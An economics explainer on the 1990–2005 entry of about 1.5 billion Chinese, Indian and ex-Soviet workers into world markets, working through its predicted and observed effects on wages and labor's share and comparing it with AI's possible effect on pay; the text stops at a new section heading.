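# What the Entry of 1.5 Billion Workers into World Markets Predicts about Wages under AI

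## What happened when 1.5 billion workers joined world markets, and why is it compared with AI?

Between about 1990 and 2005, China, India and the countries of the former Soviet bloc opened their economies to world trade and foreign investment. About 1.5 billion people worked in those countries, roughly as many as in all the market economies they were joining. In *The Great Doubling*, the 2005 lecture that gave the change its name, the Harvard labor economist Richard Freeman said he expected it to push down pay in rich countries for decades, because the newcomers brought a great deal of labor and very little equipment for it to work with. In 2026 economists are discussing the episode again because they want a precedent for what happens to wages when AI systems can do people's jobs, and this is probably one of the largest sudden increases in competition for work in history.

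### Who joined, and when

During the Cold War, workers in these countries hardly competed with workers elsewhere. In *Labor Market Imbalances*, a paper for a Boston Federal Reserve conference, Freeman attributed this to trade barriers, self-contained capital markets and very little emigration to the rich countries. An employer in Ohio, for example, could look for cheaper labor in Mexico but not in Guangdong.

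The barriers came down at different speeds. China had gradually let markets into its planned economy since the late 1970s, and in July 1986 it asked to rejoin the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the forerunner of the World Trade Organization (WTO). The talks took 15 years. A chronology on the website of the Institute for Agriculture and Trade Policy lists a six-month halt after the Tiananmen Square crackdown of June 1989 and a missed target date of January 1995. China became a member on 11 December 2001, the day the WTO's *Protocol on Accession of the People's Republic of China* (2001) came into force. India had tried for decades to make most of what it consumed, and began cutting tariffs and licensing rules in 1991. Eastern Europe's communist governments fell in 1989, and the Soviet Union broke up two years later.

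Firms in rich countries responded quickly. They moved programming work to India, set up joint ventures in China and bought Chinese manufactured goods. German companies built plants in Eastern Europe, where wages were far lower than in Germany.

Freeman calculated that the workforce of the global market economy rose from 1.46 billion to 2.93 billion. He added up the number of economically active people in each country, using data from the International Labour Organization, the UN's labor agency. The slides of a Berlin lecture (Freeman 2006, in *Economic and Social Policy in the Era of Globalization*) give the split among the newcomers.

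| Millions of workers, 2000 | Without the entrants | With the entrants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advanced economies | 460 | 460 |
| Developing economies already in the market | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| China | – | 760 |
| India | – | 440 |
| Former Soviet bloc | – | 260 |
| Total (Freeman's own, so the rounded parts fall slightly short) | 1,460 | 2,930 |

Both columns are for the year 2000. The "before" column is Freeman's estimate of how many workers the market economy would have had that year if China, India and the Soviet bloc had stayed out. The Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, reproduced the numbers in a chart, *The great doubling*, but presented them as growth between the end of the 1980s and the end of the 1990s. The workforce of the countries already in the market economy had also been growing, from about 960 million in 1980 to 1.46 billion in 2000, mostly because the poorer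 ones had growing populations, as Freeman wrote in The Globalist's *What Really Ails Europe (and America)* (2010).

He also pointed out there that the newcomers "had existed before then". Chinese farmers, Indian clerks and Russian machinists had been working all along, producing for people in their own countries. Joining world markets changed whom they competed with and whom they could trade with. So this was an unusual labor supply shock (a sudden change in the number of workers competing for jobs), because the workers brought their own output and spending with them.

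The count is also very rough. A farmer in inland China who sells nothing abroad counts as much as someone sewing shirts for export in Shenzhen. In 2007, economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) instead weighted each country's working-age population by its exports as a share of GDP, so that a country with 100 million people of working age and exports worth a fifth of GDP counts as 20 million. Jaumotte and Tytell (2007), in *Labor Globalization*, reported that by this measure the global labor force had quadrupled since 1980. The stricter measure gives a larger multiple than the simple count, though it starts from a much smaller base and covers a longer period. The Oxford economist Andrew Glyn (2007), in *Explaining Labor's Declining Share of National Income*, compared the two and called the expansion unprecedented by either measure.

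In a Melbourne talk, *Globalisation and Developing Labour Market Problems*, Freeman (2007) granted that the IMF's objection about the farmers was "sort of true" but said that the minute jobs open up in China, the peasants come running into the cities. On that view, every farmer is a potential competitor and belongs in the count. This seems right about where wages might go over twenty years, but much less convincing about how many people an American machinist was competing with in 2000.

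### Twice the workers, not much more capital

How new workers affect wages depends largely on the capital-labor ratio, the value of machines, buildings and other equipment per worker. In his fullest account, *The new global labor market*, Freeman (2008) asked readers to imagine a mad economist who doubles the American workforce by cloning. Twice as many people would look for work at the same businesses, and wages would fall. But if the country's factories, offices and machines also doubled, employers would want twice as many workers, and nobody would be worse off.

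The entrants had little capital. India was one of the world's poorest countries. China was also poor and had destroyed some of its capital under Mao. The Soviet bloc had invested heavily, but in weapons and heavy industry, and after German reunification the West Germans found many Eastern factories too outmoded or polluting to keep. Freeman told his Melbourne audience that, by some estimates, these factories had subtracted value from the economy because they burned so much subsidized energy.

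To put a number on the shortfall he needed each country's capital stock, which statisticians have to estimate because nobody counts it directly. The Penn World Tables, a database of national accounts for nearly every country, did have investment year by year. In a footnote to the draft of his Boston paper, Freeman (2006), in *Labor Market Imbalances*, explained that he had cumulated these flows by the perpetual inventory method. Each year's capital is last year's capital, minus what has worn out, plus new investment:

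K(t) = (1 − d) × K(t − 1) + I(t)

Here K is capital, I is investment, and d is the fraction of capital that wears out in a year. Freeman ran the calculation with d at 5 percent and at 10 percent, and marked down communist-era capital for its low productivity. Then he added up the countries' capital and divided it by the number of workers, once without the entrants and once with them.

The Berlin slides have the results in dollars. For 2000, capital per worker comes to $61,300 without the entrants and $37,600 with them, so the ratio fell to 61 percent of what it would have been. For 1990 the figures are $53,500 and $29,800, or 56 percent. In Melbourne he said "55 or so percent", and that is how the range of 55 to 61 percent arises. (The essay in The Globalist has the ratio cut "by" 55 to 60 percent. His other versions make it clear that he meant "to".)

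If the entrants had brought no capital, doubling the number of workers would have cut the capital-labor ratio in 2000 to 50 percent of what it would have been without them. For the ratio to be 61 percent, they must have added about 23 percent to the existing capital, or some $14,000 per newcomer against $61,300 for everyone else. A good part of that $14,000 is guesswork. Freeman assumed that the ex-Soviet countries had a capital-labor ratio of 15 percent of the American one, and he did not separate housing from machinery anywhere, although housing adds less to a worker's output. Still, fairly large errors would not change the conclusion. If the entrants brought twice as much capital as he thought, the ratio would still have fallen a lot, to about 73 percent.

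A more basic doubt is whether to use the ratio of the world's capital to its workers at all, since it determines pay only to the extent that there is a single world market. The trade economist Alan Deardorff, who commented on Freeman's paper at the Boston conference, agreed with him that the effect was to push wages down and the return to capital up, but expected it to be small. He argued that countries trade so much less than they would if trade were frictionless that, for this purpose, they look more like separate economies than one merged economy.

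Freeman expected capital per worker to recover. The World Bank put China's savings rate at 40 to 50 percent, and although China was far poorer than the United States, it was already saving about as much in total. He forecast that capital per worker would take about three decades to return to its level before the entry, and longer to reach the level it would have had if the three had stayed out.

Freeman thought those decades could go well or badly, and that policy would have a good deal to do with the outcome. In his good scenario, wages in China and India catch up fast, their engineers help develop new products, and prices fall. The rich countries keep a lead in enough industries to stay at the center of new technology, world savings rise, and the United States spends part of its growth on programs such as national health insurance and tax credits for workers whose pay has stalled. In his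 bad scenario, only the modern sectors of China and India gain, and the rural poor remain poor enough to hold down wages in the cities. Americans go on saving little, so the world's capital grows slowly. Voters blame globalization and put up trade barriers, and in the worst case a global "superelite" controls a mass of struggling poor.

### The comparison with AI

Neither scenario involves AI. The economists who made the comparison in 2026 were mostly thinking of China, and they dated the shock from its WTO entry in 2001, a year after the doubling was complete by Freeman's count.

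Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, wrote in Apollo's *Is AI the new China shock?* (5 May 2026) that Chinese competition hit American manufacturing hard after 2001, but that national unemployment stayed remarkably low because service jobs, exports and new businesses offset much of the damage. He thinks AI is "following the same playbook", this time with office work instead of factory work, and that the opportunities it creates will more than replace the jobs lost today. As support, he noted that half of job growth since 1980 came from occupations that did not exist then.

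The precedent is encouraging, but the unemployment rate is a weak test of it. A machinist who loses a job at $30 an hour and finds another at $18 is not counted as unemployed, and neither is one who gives up looking. In *The gains will be substantial*, a report for Fortune, Rogelberg (2026) presented Slok's view alongside that of David Autor, an economist who helped coin the term "China shock" and who rejects the parallel.

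Jared Franz is an economist at Capital Group, another investment firm, which manages $3.6 trillion. *Is AI the new China Shock?* (Franz, 2026) appeared in October and compares the two mainly as investment booms. Annual fixed investment in China rose from about $360 billion in 2000 to $3.2 trillion in 2010, and totaled about $20 trillion over the decade after adjusting for inflation. For AI, Franz cites estimates of $10 trillion to $15 trillion worldwide over the next ten years for chips, data centers, power, cooling and networking. Five American technology companies account for about $800 billion of capital spending in 2026 alone. Franz argues that China's factories made goods cheap and that AI is now making cognitive work cheap too.

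Franz is much more worried than Slok. AI may spread faster than China's boom did, because it doesn't require hundreds of millions of people to move to cities. If AI mostly replaces cognitive workers instead of helping them, Franz thinks the consequences for inequality could be severe. He recalls the displaced workers, hollowed-out communities and populist backlash that followed the China shock.

Freeman and Franz describe different stages of the same process. For Freeman, China's entry made capital scarce, and for Franz it set off the largest capital spending boom the world had seen. That boom was the saving Freeman was counting on to bring the ratio of capital to labor back up. Freeman's Berlin figures imply that all the entrants together had about $21 trillion of capital in 2000, and by Franz's count China alone then invested about $20 trillion in ten years. The comparison is rough because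 the two sums use different prices and the second ignores depreciation. With AI there is no such delay between the workers arriving and the capital catching up, because the new competitor is itself equipment.

Slok and Franz both work for asset management firms, and their questions reflect that. Slok asks whether the economy as a whole will absorb the shock, and Franz asks whether the boom is large enough to affect growth, interest rates and asset prices. Someone wondering about their own pay has different questions, and the comparison with China tends to combine three of them.

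The doubling of the global workforce affected average real wages, meaning what people's pay will buy, in two opposing ways. The new workers competed for jobs, which put downward pressure on pay, but they also made shoes, shirts and toys cheaper, so the same pay bought more.

Labor's share of income, the fraction of national income paid to people for work rather than to the owners of capital, can fall while wages rise. Suppose a country's income is 100 and workers receive 60 of it. Income then grows to 150 and labor's share drops to 54 percent. Workers now receive 81, which is 35 percent more than before, while the owners' income has grown from 40 to 69. Jaumotte and Tytell described this pattern in the advanced economies, where labor's share had fallen by about 7 percentage points since the early 1980s even as workers' total real pay grew. People who accept the same figures can therefore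 disagree about whether globalization was good for labor.

The studies of the China shock were about particular places. A furniture town can permanently lose its factories while the national wage rises and the unemployment rate stays as low as Slok says it did.

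## What should doubling the number of workers do to wages and labor's share?

To estimate what Freeman's 61 percent figure for equipment means for pay, economists use a production function, an equation for how much an economy makes with a given amount of capital and labor. With the most common one, Freeman's figure implies that wages fall by about 15 percent and labor's share of income stays the same. Under most changes to the equation, wages still fall, but labor's share changes too.

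### From capital per worker to the wage

The common equation is the Cobb-Douglas production function:

Y = K^a × L^(1 − a)

Here Y is output, K is capital, L is the number of workers, and a is a number that economists usually set at about one third. If K and L both double, so does Y. If only L doubles, Y goes up by only 59 percent, because each worker has half as much capital to work with.

A firm in a competitive market keeps hiring as long as another worker adds more output than he or she costs. The wage therefore ends up equal to the marginal product of labor, which is the extra output from one more worker. Differentiating Y with respect to L gives the wage, w, and differentiating it with respect to K gives the return to capital, r:

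w = (1 − a) × (K/L)^a

r = a × (K/L)^(a − 1)

The wage and the return to capital both depend only on the ratio of capital to labor. If a is one third and the ratio falls to 61 percent of its old level, wages fall 15 percent, since 0.61^(1/3) is 0.85. The return to capital rises 39 percent, since 0.61^(−2/3) is 1.39. If the ratio falls to 55 percent, the bottom of Freeman's range, wages fall 18 percent and the return rises 49 percent.

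With this function, labor's share (wL/Y) always equals 1 − a, or two thirds, because the wage and output per worker fall by the same 15 percent.

That holds for the merged economy as a whole, but not for the people of the old market economies. Suppose they earn 100 before the merger, with 67 going to workers and 33 to owners of capital. Afterwards, their workers earn 57 and their owners earn 46, because the owners can get a higher return by using their equipment with Chinese and Indian labor. Their total income rises 3 percent, but labor's share of it falls from 67 percent to 55 percent. In reality, capital doesn't move across borders freely enough for a shift this large, but the shift should be in the same direction.

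The calculation also assumes that a newcomer produces as much as an incumbent with the same equipment. If a newcomer counts as only half a worker, because of less schooling or poorer technology, the ratio falls to about 81 percent and the wage drops by less than 7 percent. Even a very large error in the capital estimates would matter less. If the entrants brought twice as much capital as Freeman estimated, wages would still fall by 10 percent.

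### When extra workers reduce labor's share

The constant labor share is a product of the equation chosen. Cobb-Douglas assumes that the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily capital and labor replace each other, is exactly 1. This means that when wages rise by 1 percent relative to the cost of capital, firms use 1 percent more capital per worker. A more general function lets the elasticity, σ, take other values:

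Y = [b × K^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − b) × L^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

The number b sets the weight of capital. As σ approaches 1 the function turns into Cobb-Douglas. Working out the wage and the return to capital as before, and dividing what owners receive by what workers receive, gives

rK/wL = b/(1 − b) × (K/L)^((σ − 1)/σ)

If labor starts with two thirds of income, the ratio of capital's income to labor's starts at one half. With σ at 0.6, the exponent is −2/3, so the drop in capital per worker to 61 percent raises the income ratio by 39 percent, to 0.695. Labor's share then falls to 1/1.695, or 59 percent. With σ at 1.5, the exponent is 1/3, so the income ratio falls to 0.424 and labor's share rises to 70 percent.

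| Elasticity of substitution | Labor's share after the shock | Wage | Return to capital |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 59% | −26% | +68% |
| 1 | 67% | −15% | +39% |
| 1.5 | 70% | −10% | +25% |

Labor's share rises if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is above 1 and falls if it is below 1. This is because labor's income is the wage times the number of workers, and the shock lowers the wage while raising the number of workers. With 64 percent more workers for each unit of capital, labor's income keeps pace with capital's if the wage, relative to the return to capital, falls by no more than 39 percent. The relative wage falls by 39 percent at an elasticity of 1, 56 percent at 0.6, and 28 percent at 1.5.

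Trucking is close to the low end. A truck needs one driver, so 64 percent more drivers per truck will not move much more freight, and the drivers will underbid each other for the jobs. Digging is closer to the high end. A contractor can use one excavator or many workers with shovels, and a modest cut in wages is enough to make the workers worth hiring.

But the wage falls in every row of the table. At an elasticity of 1.5, labor's share would rise, but the average worker would earn 10 percent less.

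The true elasticity is hard to estimate. The Czech National Bank's *Death to the Cobb-Douglas Production Function?* reports on 3,186 estimates from 121 studies, which average close to 1. But researchers and journals seem to favor results near 1, and correcting for that lowers the average to 0.5. Giving preference to the data and methods the survey rates as better lowers it further, to 0.3.

Those lower numbers imply some wild results here. At 0.5, labor's share drops to 55 percent and wages fall by almost a third. At 0.3, the share drops to 39 percent and wages fall by more than half. The roughly 7 points that labor lost in the advanced economies after the early 1980s come nowhere near this. Either capital and labor replace each other more easily over decades than over the few years most studies cover, or the world was never close to being one labor market with a fixed stock of capital. Probably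 both are true. (A similar elasticity, between labor and AI, decides the sign of the wage effect in growth models of AI such as that of Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*.)

### How saving restores the ratio

The analysis so far has held the stock of capital fixed after the shock. In Robert Solow's 1950s growth model, people save a constant fraction of their income, and this saving slowly restores capital per worker.

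The lecture slides *The Solow Model* (2026) put an economy's capital at roughly three times its annual output, so an economy with output of 100 would have capital of about 300. If 5 percent of capital wears out each year, the workforce grows by 1 percent and technology improves by 2 percent, the economy must invest 8 percent of its capital, or 24, each year for capital to keep pace. If capital per worker then falls to 61 percent of its old level, capital is 183 and output is 85 on the same scale. People still save 24 percent of their income, about 20, but keeping pace now takes only 15. The other 5 or so adds to capital per worker, which grows about 3 percent faster than normal in the first year. The surplus then shrinks as capital per worker recovers.

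Dalgaard (2007), in *Calculating the Time It Takes to Get Half Way to Steady State*, derives the fraction of the remaining gap that the economy closes each year. It is roughly (1 − a) times the rate at which capital must grow just to keep pace. With the numbers above, this is two thirds of 8 percent, or 5.3 percent a year, so half the gap is gone after 13 years. After 30 years, capital per worker is about 92 percent of what it would have been without the shock, and the wage is 3 percent lower. Someone who started work on the day of the shock would earn about 7 percent less, on average over those 30 years, than they would have without it.

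Freeman's forecast of three decades is much slower than this, even though it was only for a return to the old level. Normal growth speeds up that return, which takes about 12 years in the Solow model.

For comparison, he pointed out that Western Europe and Japan took about 30 years after the Second World War to reach rough parity with the United States, and that Korea took about 50 years to go from very poor to the second tier of advanced economies. But those countries were also catching up in technology, which takes longer than buying machines. China's investment boom after 2000 is another reason to think three decades is too long an estimate. Since the 1.5 billion workers joined over some 15 years, saving had begun to close the gap before the last of them arrived, so wages should never have fallen by the full 15 percent.

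### How workers abroad affect pay at home

Hardly any of the 1.5 billion workers moved to a rich country. They competed with workers there through the goods they made, and economists have a separate theory for this kind of competition. Wolfgang Stolper and Paul Samuelson published its central theorem in 1941. Krugman (2008), in *Trade and Wages, Reconsidered*, gives the theorem as the textbook reason to expect that trade with poor countries can greatly change the distribution of income.

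Chicago Policy Review's *Anything But Conventional* (2012) explains it using a world with two goods, one of which needs relatively more unskilled labor. Suppose a shirt takes three hours of unskilled work and one of skilled work, and a valve takes one hour of unskilled work and three of skilled work. Unskilled workers earn $10 an hour and skilled workers earn $20. Competition keeps prices equal to costs, so a shirt sells for $50 and a valve for $70.

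Then imports push the price of shirts down by 10 percent, to $45. If the country goes on making both goods, and the hours per item stay the same, wages have to satisfy two equations, with u for the unskilled wage and s for the skilled one:

3u + s = 45

u + 3s = 70

The only solution is a wage of $8.13 for unskilled workers and $20.63 for skilled ones. Unskilled pay has fallen by 19 percent, nearly twice the percentage fall in the price of shirts. An unskilled worker is therefore worse off even if he spends his entire wage on shirts, while skilled workers are better off whatever they buy. The same reasoning applies if labor replaces unskilled workers and capital replaces skilled ones.

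The number of workers in the country doesn't appear in either equation, so any country that makes both goods by the same methods and sells them at the same prices must have the same wages. In the late 1940s Samuelson worked this idea out as factor price equalization, the tendency of trade in goods to pull wages together across countries even if nobody emigrates.

Samuelson returned to the subject in *Where Ricardo and Mill Rebut and Confirm Arguments of Mainstream Economists* (2004). He wrote that American workers once had something close to a monopoly on the country's superb capital and know-how, and that this was an important reason even janitors and house cleaners earned so much by world standards. As the capital and know-how spread abroad after 1945, he argued, workers in Europe and then around the Pacific put the same pressure on American lower-middle-class pay that mass immigration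 would have.

All of this assumes that the rich country still makes shirts. Once its last shirt factory has closed, the first equation no longer constrains wages. If the price of shirts then drops from $45 to $35, buyers gain, and the country has no shirtmakers left to be hurt. Edwards and Lawrence (2010), in *US Trade and Wages*, argued that the standard theory is very sensitive to this assumption, so they did not accept that cheap imports since the 1990s had been a powerful cause of American wage inequality.

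Krugman found that most of the growth in imports from very low-wage countries was in goods like computers, which take a lot of skill to produce. Such imports would seem to have little effect on unskilled wages, but he also thought that developing countries were specializing within these industries. A laptop from China may contain mostly assembly work, so its trade category is a poor guide to whose labor it replaces. At a joint event with Freeman, *Globalization and Living Standards* (2009), the trade economist Edward Leamer concluded that wages generally hold up in capital-intensive industries, stay low in labor-intensive ones and fluctuate in mixed ones.

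### When a rival catches up

In the shirt example, the country can still gain overall because the winners gain more than the losers lose. Samuelson's 2004 article attacked the belief that this always happens. He used a model in which labor is the only input and all workers in a country are alike, so income per head equals the real wage.

In Samuelson's example, the United States has 100 workers and China has 1,000. He numbers the two goods, but we will call them aircraft and clothing. An American worker can make 2 units of aircraft or 0.5 of clothing, and a Chinese worker can make 0.05 units of aircraft or 0.2 of clothing. People in both countries spend half their income on each good. Samuelson measures real income by the geometric mean of the quantities consumed, which is the square root of their product.

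Without trade, Americans put 50 workers into each industry and get 100 units of aircraft and 25 of clothing. The geometric mean of the two is 50, or 0.5 per head. With trade, the United States makes only aircraft (200 units), China makes only clothing (200 units), and they swap half their output. Each country then consumes 100 units of each good, and American income per head rises to 1.0. He then examines what happens when Chinese workers become more productive at making either clothing or aircraft.

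| Real income per head | United States | China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No trade | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Free trade | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| China becomes 4 times as productive in clothing | 2.00 | 0.20 |
| China instead becomes 16 times as productive in aircraft | 0.50 | 0.20 |

China does equally well in the last two rows, but the results for the United States are very different. When China improves at what it already exports, clothing gets cheaper and Americans benefit. When it improves at what the Americans export, a worker in either country can make four times as many units of aircraft as of clothing. Neither country can then gain by specializing, so trade stops. Americans have to make their own clothing again, which they do badly, and they lose all their gains from trade.

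Nobody is unemployed in this model, and the loss doesn't go away when workers retrain. It lasts as long as the new technology does.

Samuelson himself called the example overdramatic. Trade also doesn't grow in it, whereas actual trade with China grew enormously in the years when it was supposed to be hurting Americans. In an appendix, he adds a third good that both countries make at first, then doubles Chinese productivity in it, which is just enough to end American production of that good. Trade now grows because Americans import all they use of the third good, but their real income still falls by 20.6 percent.

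He didn't think any of this justified tariffs, which he called "the breeder of economic arteriosclerosis." He also doubted that American living standards had fallen in absolute terms, but he suspected that foreign competitors had made them rise more slowly, as a headwind slows the leading rider in a bicycle race.

Freeman reported that some trade specialists reacted badly to Samuelson's argument because they already knew the theory and thought it would never matter in practice. Freeman sided with Samuelson because rich countries no longer had a near monopoly on educated workers. The United States' share of the world's university students fell from about 30 percent in 1970 to 12 percent in 2006, and its share of new doctorates fell from about half in the early 1970s to 18 percent in 2004. Over 750 multinational firms had set up research centers in China.

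This is good evidence that China could compete in advanced industries. It doesn't settle whether Americans lost on balance, because China was also getting much better at making the things it already sold them, and in Samuelson's model that is a gain for them. We need data to tell which effect was larger. His model also leaves out differences among workers, which he considered his most important omission. He noted that even when a country's winners gain enough to compensate its losers, they may never do so.

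### Workers who arrived in person

Economists can't repeat the doubling, but a few countries and cities have suddenly taken in many workers for reasons unrelated to local wages. Two of these cases have received most of the attention.

Soviet Jews began moving to Israel in large numbers in late 1989, after the Soviet Union eased its restrictions on emigration. Between 1990 and 1997, 711,000 arrived in a country that had 4.56 million people at the start (Eckstein and Weiss 2001, *The Integration of Immigrants from the Former Soviet Union*). The working-age population rose by 11.6 percent in 1990–92. The immigrants were very well educated, and those who came before the end of 1993 included 57,400 engineers, compared with 30,200 in Israel in 1989.

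With no new capital, the Cobb-Douglas formula gives a 3.6 percent fall in wages. Eckstein and Weiss found no clear break in the average wage. It dipped slightly at first, mostly because the immigrants themselves started in badly paid jobs. The pay of Israelis with 16 or more years of schooling stayed flat until 1994 and then rose a little. Eckstein and Weiss argue that investment caught up with the workforce after a delay, and that the workforce grew more slowly than a head count suggests. Immigrants initially earned about half as much as Israelis with similar schooling and experience, and the gap narrowed as they learned the local market. When Eckstein and Weiss weighted the immigrants by relative pay, the capital-labor ratio stayed roughly constant. This method is imperfect, because low pay can also reflect a glut of engineers, but it fits the wage data well.

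In *The Impact Of Mass Migration On The Israeli Labor Market* (2001), Rachel Friedberg found that native wages grew substantially more slowly in occupations that took in more immigrants. That could just mean that immigrants ended up in occupations where pay was already doing badly. When she used the occupations they had held in the Soviet Union, which Israeli pay could not have influenced, to predict where they would work, the negative effect on native wages disappeared.

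Cohen-Goldner and Paserman (2011), in *The dynamic impact of immigration on natives' labor market outcomes*, found that a 10 percent increase in the share of immigrants in a segment of the labor market lowered natives' wages by 1 to 3 percent, but the effect disappeared after four to seven years. They found no effect on employment.

The other case is the Mariel boatlift. On 20 April 1980 Fidel Castro announced that Cubans could leave from the port of Mariel, and about 125,000 had left by the autumn. Many settled in Miami. According to *Labour by Design* (2022), a review of work by David Card and two other economists, they increased the city's labor force by 7 percent within months. In 1990 Card compared Miami with Atlanta, Houston, Los Angeles and Tampa–St. Petersburg and found that wages and unemployment had moved in much the same way in all five cities, even for less-skilled workers.

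Card's influential result is weaker evidence against the theory than it may appear. Under the formula, 8 percent more workers with no new capital would lower the average wage by less than 3 percent, which is easy to miss in survey data. Miami's labor market also showed signs of strain. *Modeling Migration-Induced Unemployment* (2023) cites Card's own finding that Cuban unemployment in Miami was about 3 percentage points higher than expected in 1980–81, and a later estimate that vacancies per job seeker fell 40 percent relative to comparable cities.

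Harvard economist George Borjas argued in *The Wage Impact of the Marielitos* (2017) that Card had looked at the wrong people. About 60 percent of the arrivals had not finished high school, so they increased Miami's workforce by 8.4 percent but the number of high school dropouts in it by 18.4 percent. He found that wages fell by 10 to 30 percent among non-Hispanic male dropouts aged 25 to 59.

But few men fit that description, and Borjas's main survey included only 15 to 27 of them a year up to 1989. In *The Labor Market Effects of Refugee Waves*, Clemens and Hunt (2019) found that the share of Black men in this group jumped at about the time of the boatlift, for unrelated reasons. Black dropouts earned less than other dropouts, so the group's average wage would have fallen even if nobody had taken a pay cut.

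Borjas replied that the jump, from 36 to 63 percent, came the year before the boatlift, and that the share then held steady until 1983 while wages kept falling. After adjusting for race, he still found that dropouts' wages in 1984–86 were 29 percent lower than in a weighted average of other cities chosen to resemble Miami. In a second survey he used, which had more men (usually 35 to 55 a year), the same comparison shows a fall of 11.5 percent. A comparison with Card's four cities shows a fall of about 2 percent, which is indistinguishable from zero. The larger survey deserves more weight, and it suggests that dropouts' wages fell by between zero and about 12 percent.

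A more recent study, *Correlated Synthetic Controls* (2025), follows the same individuals over time, which avoids the problem of a changing sample. It finds that wages fell somewhat among Florida workers without a college degree but not among those with one, though the first group had only 25 people and the second only 17.

Even on Borjas's reading, the wages of Miami's dropouts had recovered by 1990. Both Miami and Israel recovered faster than the 13-year half-life would suggest, possibly because Miami could draw on capital from the rest of the United States and Israel on capital from abroad. When the workforce of the entire world economy doubles, there is no outside capital to draw on, so the extra equipment has to be financed from the world's own saving.

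## What happened to wages around the world after 1990?

Between 1990 and the 2010s, real pay multiplied in Chinese cities, roughly doubled in India and hardly changed in Mexico. In the United States, it grew much faster for the well paid than for everyone else. Average wages in rich countries show no obvious 15 percent drop, though a drop spread over many years would be hard to see. The world's saving rebuilt capital per worker, probably sooner than Freeman expected, and China accounted for a very large part of the rebuilding.

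### Pay by country and group

The table combines Freeman's figure for China with three official sources: the International Labour Organization's *India Wage Report* (2018), the average wage series of the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), and the Congressional Research Service's *Real Wage Trends, 1979 to 2019* (2020). All the changes are adjusted for inflation.

| Workers | Period | Change in real pay | Source |
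| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China, urban workers | 1990–2002 | More than doubled | Freeman |
| India, average daily wage | 1993/94–2011/12 | Almost doubled | International Labour Organization |
| Mexico, average | 1990–2020 | Almost none | OECD |
| United States, average | 1990–2020 | About +48% | OECD |
| Germany, average | 1990–2020 | About +34% | OECD |
| Japan, average | 1990–2020 | About +4% | OECD |
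| Italy, average | 1990–2020 | About −3% | OECD |
| United States, near the bottom (10th percentile) | 1979–2019 | +6.5% | Congressional Research Service |
| United States, middle | 1979–2019 | +8.8% | Congressional Research Service |
| United States, near the top (90th percentile) | 1979–2019 | +41% | Congressional Research Service |

The formula behind the 15 percent figure also predicts that the newcomers' pay should have risen by 39 percent. By Freeman's numbers, they went from about $14,000 of capital each to a share in a world with $37,600 per worker, and (37.6/14)^(1/3) is 1.39. Chinese city workers gained far more than this in twelve years, so most of their raise must have come from something other than access to the rest of the world's equipment. China was also adopting better technology, moving farmers into factories and investing heavily at home. Wages also kept rising. *The End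 of Cheap Chinese Labor* (Li et al., 2012) puts the average urban wage at $5,487 in 2010, up from an inflation-adjusted $1,004 in 1978. By 2010, Chinese workers cost about as much as workers in Thailand or the Philippines.

Russia is the exception among the entrants. Its real wages fell by more than half in the 1990s as the planned economy collapsed, and foreign competition had little to do with the decline.

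Freeman thought that the doubling hurt workers in middle-income countries badly. Peru, El Salvador, Mexico and South Africa had competed with rich countries by paying lower wages, but within a few years they were competing with China, where wages were lower still. He described a 2004 Harvard conference on the end of the quotas that had divided rich countries' clothing imports among exporting countries. Union leaders from Central America reported that firms were making people work extra hours without extra pay and threatening to move to China if they refused. The threat was credible because Central American wages were three to four times Chinese wages. A Chinese researcher replied that the jobs were going to people much poorer than those losing them.

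That wage gap didn't last. The market research firm Euromonitor estimated that hourly pay in Chinese manufacturing tripled between 2005 and 2016, to $3.60, while in Mexico it fell from $2.20 to $2.10. Mexico's stagnation fits Freeman's account, but a currency crisis in 1994–95 also cut real wages there sharply, just as Chinese exports were starting to grow rapidly.

Average pay in the rich countries diverged after 1990. American, German, Japanese and Italian firms all faced competition from China, yet average pay rose by almost half in the United States and fell in Italy. National differences in productivity and policy must have mattered more for the average worker than the doubling of the global workforce.

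The gap between well-paid and badly paid Americans fits trade theory better, but the timing doesn't match. In *Trends in U.S. Wage Inequality*, Autor, Katz and Kearney (2008) found that the gap between middle and low earners widened sharply in the early 1980s, then stopped growing or shrank. If competition from unskilled workers abroad had been the main cause, that gap should have widened after 1990. The gap between high and middle earners kept growing from 1980 onward.

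### The elephant curve

The best-known picture of this period is the "elephant curve" from Christoph Lakner and Branko Milanovic's *Global Income Distribution* (2013). The paper used household surveys to rank the world's people by income in 1988 and again in 2008, and plotted real income growth at each rank. Income grew by roughly 70 to 80 percent around the middle of the ranking, where many of the people were Chinese, and by about 65 percent for the top 1 percent. It hardly grew near the 80th percentile, where many of the people were in the lower half of rich countries' income distributions. The curve is named for its shape, which has a high back, a dip and a raised trunk. Many readers took it as proof that Asia's rise had held down the incomes of the Western working class.

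The main criticism is that the people at a given rank in 2008 are not the same people, or even from the same countries, as those at that rank in 1988. In a world of ten people who earn $1,000, $2,000 and so on up to $10,000, the person at the 80th percentile is eighth from the bottom and earns $8,000. If five very poor people are then born, the person at the 80th percentile is twelfth from the bottom out of fifteen and earns $7,000. Income at the 80th percentile has dropped by an eighth, even though nobody earns less than before.

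Adam Corlett (2016) of the Resolution Foundation, a British think tank, analyzed this in *Examining an Elephant*. Poor countries' populations had grown faster, and the set of countries with surveys had changed between the two years. When he held both constant, the dip became much shallower, and much of the rest came from Japan and the former Soviet bloc. The gains in Asia clearly remain after these adjustments, but the evidence doesn't support the general claim that rich countries' lower middle classes got nothing. The curve also measures household income, which depends on taxes, benefits and how many people in the household work, as well as on wages.

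### What else was changing

The predicted 15 percent loss is measured against what workers would otherwise have earned. Spread evenly over the 15 years of the doubling, it comes to at most about 1 percent a year. American output per hour grew by roughly 1.5 percent a year before 1995 and by nearly 3 percent a year in the decade after. An increase that large could easily make a wage loss of 1 percent a year hard to detect.

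Computers also spread through offices and factories in these years and raised the demand for educated workers. The share of American private-sector workers in a union fell from about 12 percent in 1990 to 6 percent in 2020. Minimum wages, taxes and welfare rules changed differently in each country. No one can therefore say exactly how much the doubling raised or lowered any of the wage figures above.

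These causes also overlap with globalization. Freeman argued that the doubling of the global workforce shifted bargaining power toward employers, because a firm could demand concessions by threatening to move even if it never moved. If he is right, globalization caused some of the decline of unions, and an economist who subtracts the effect of unions first will underestimate the harm from globalization. However, American unions had been shrinking since the 1950s, decades before the doubling.

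### What models say about China's effect on other countries
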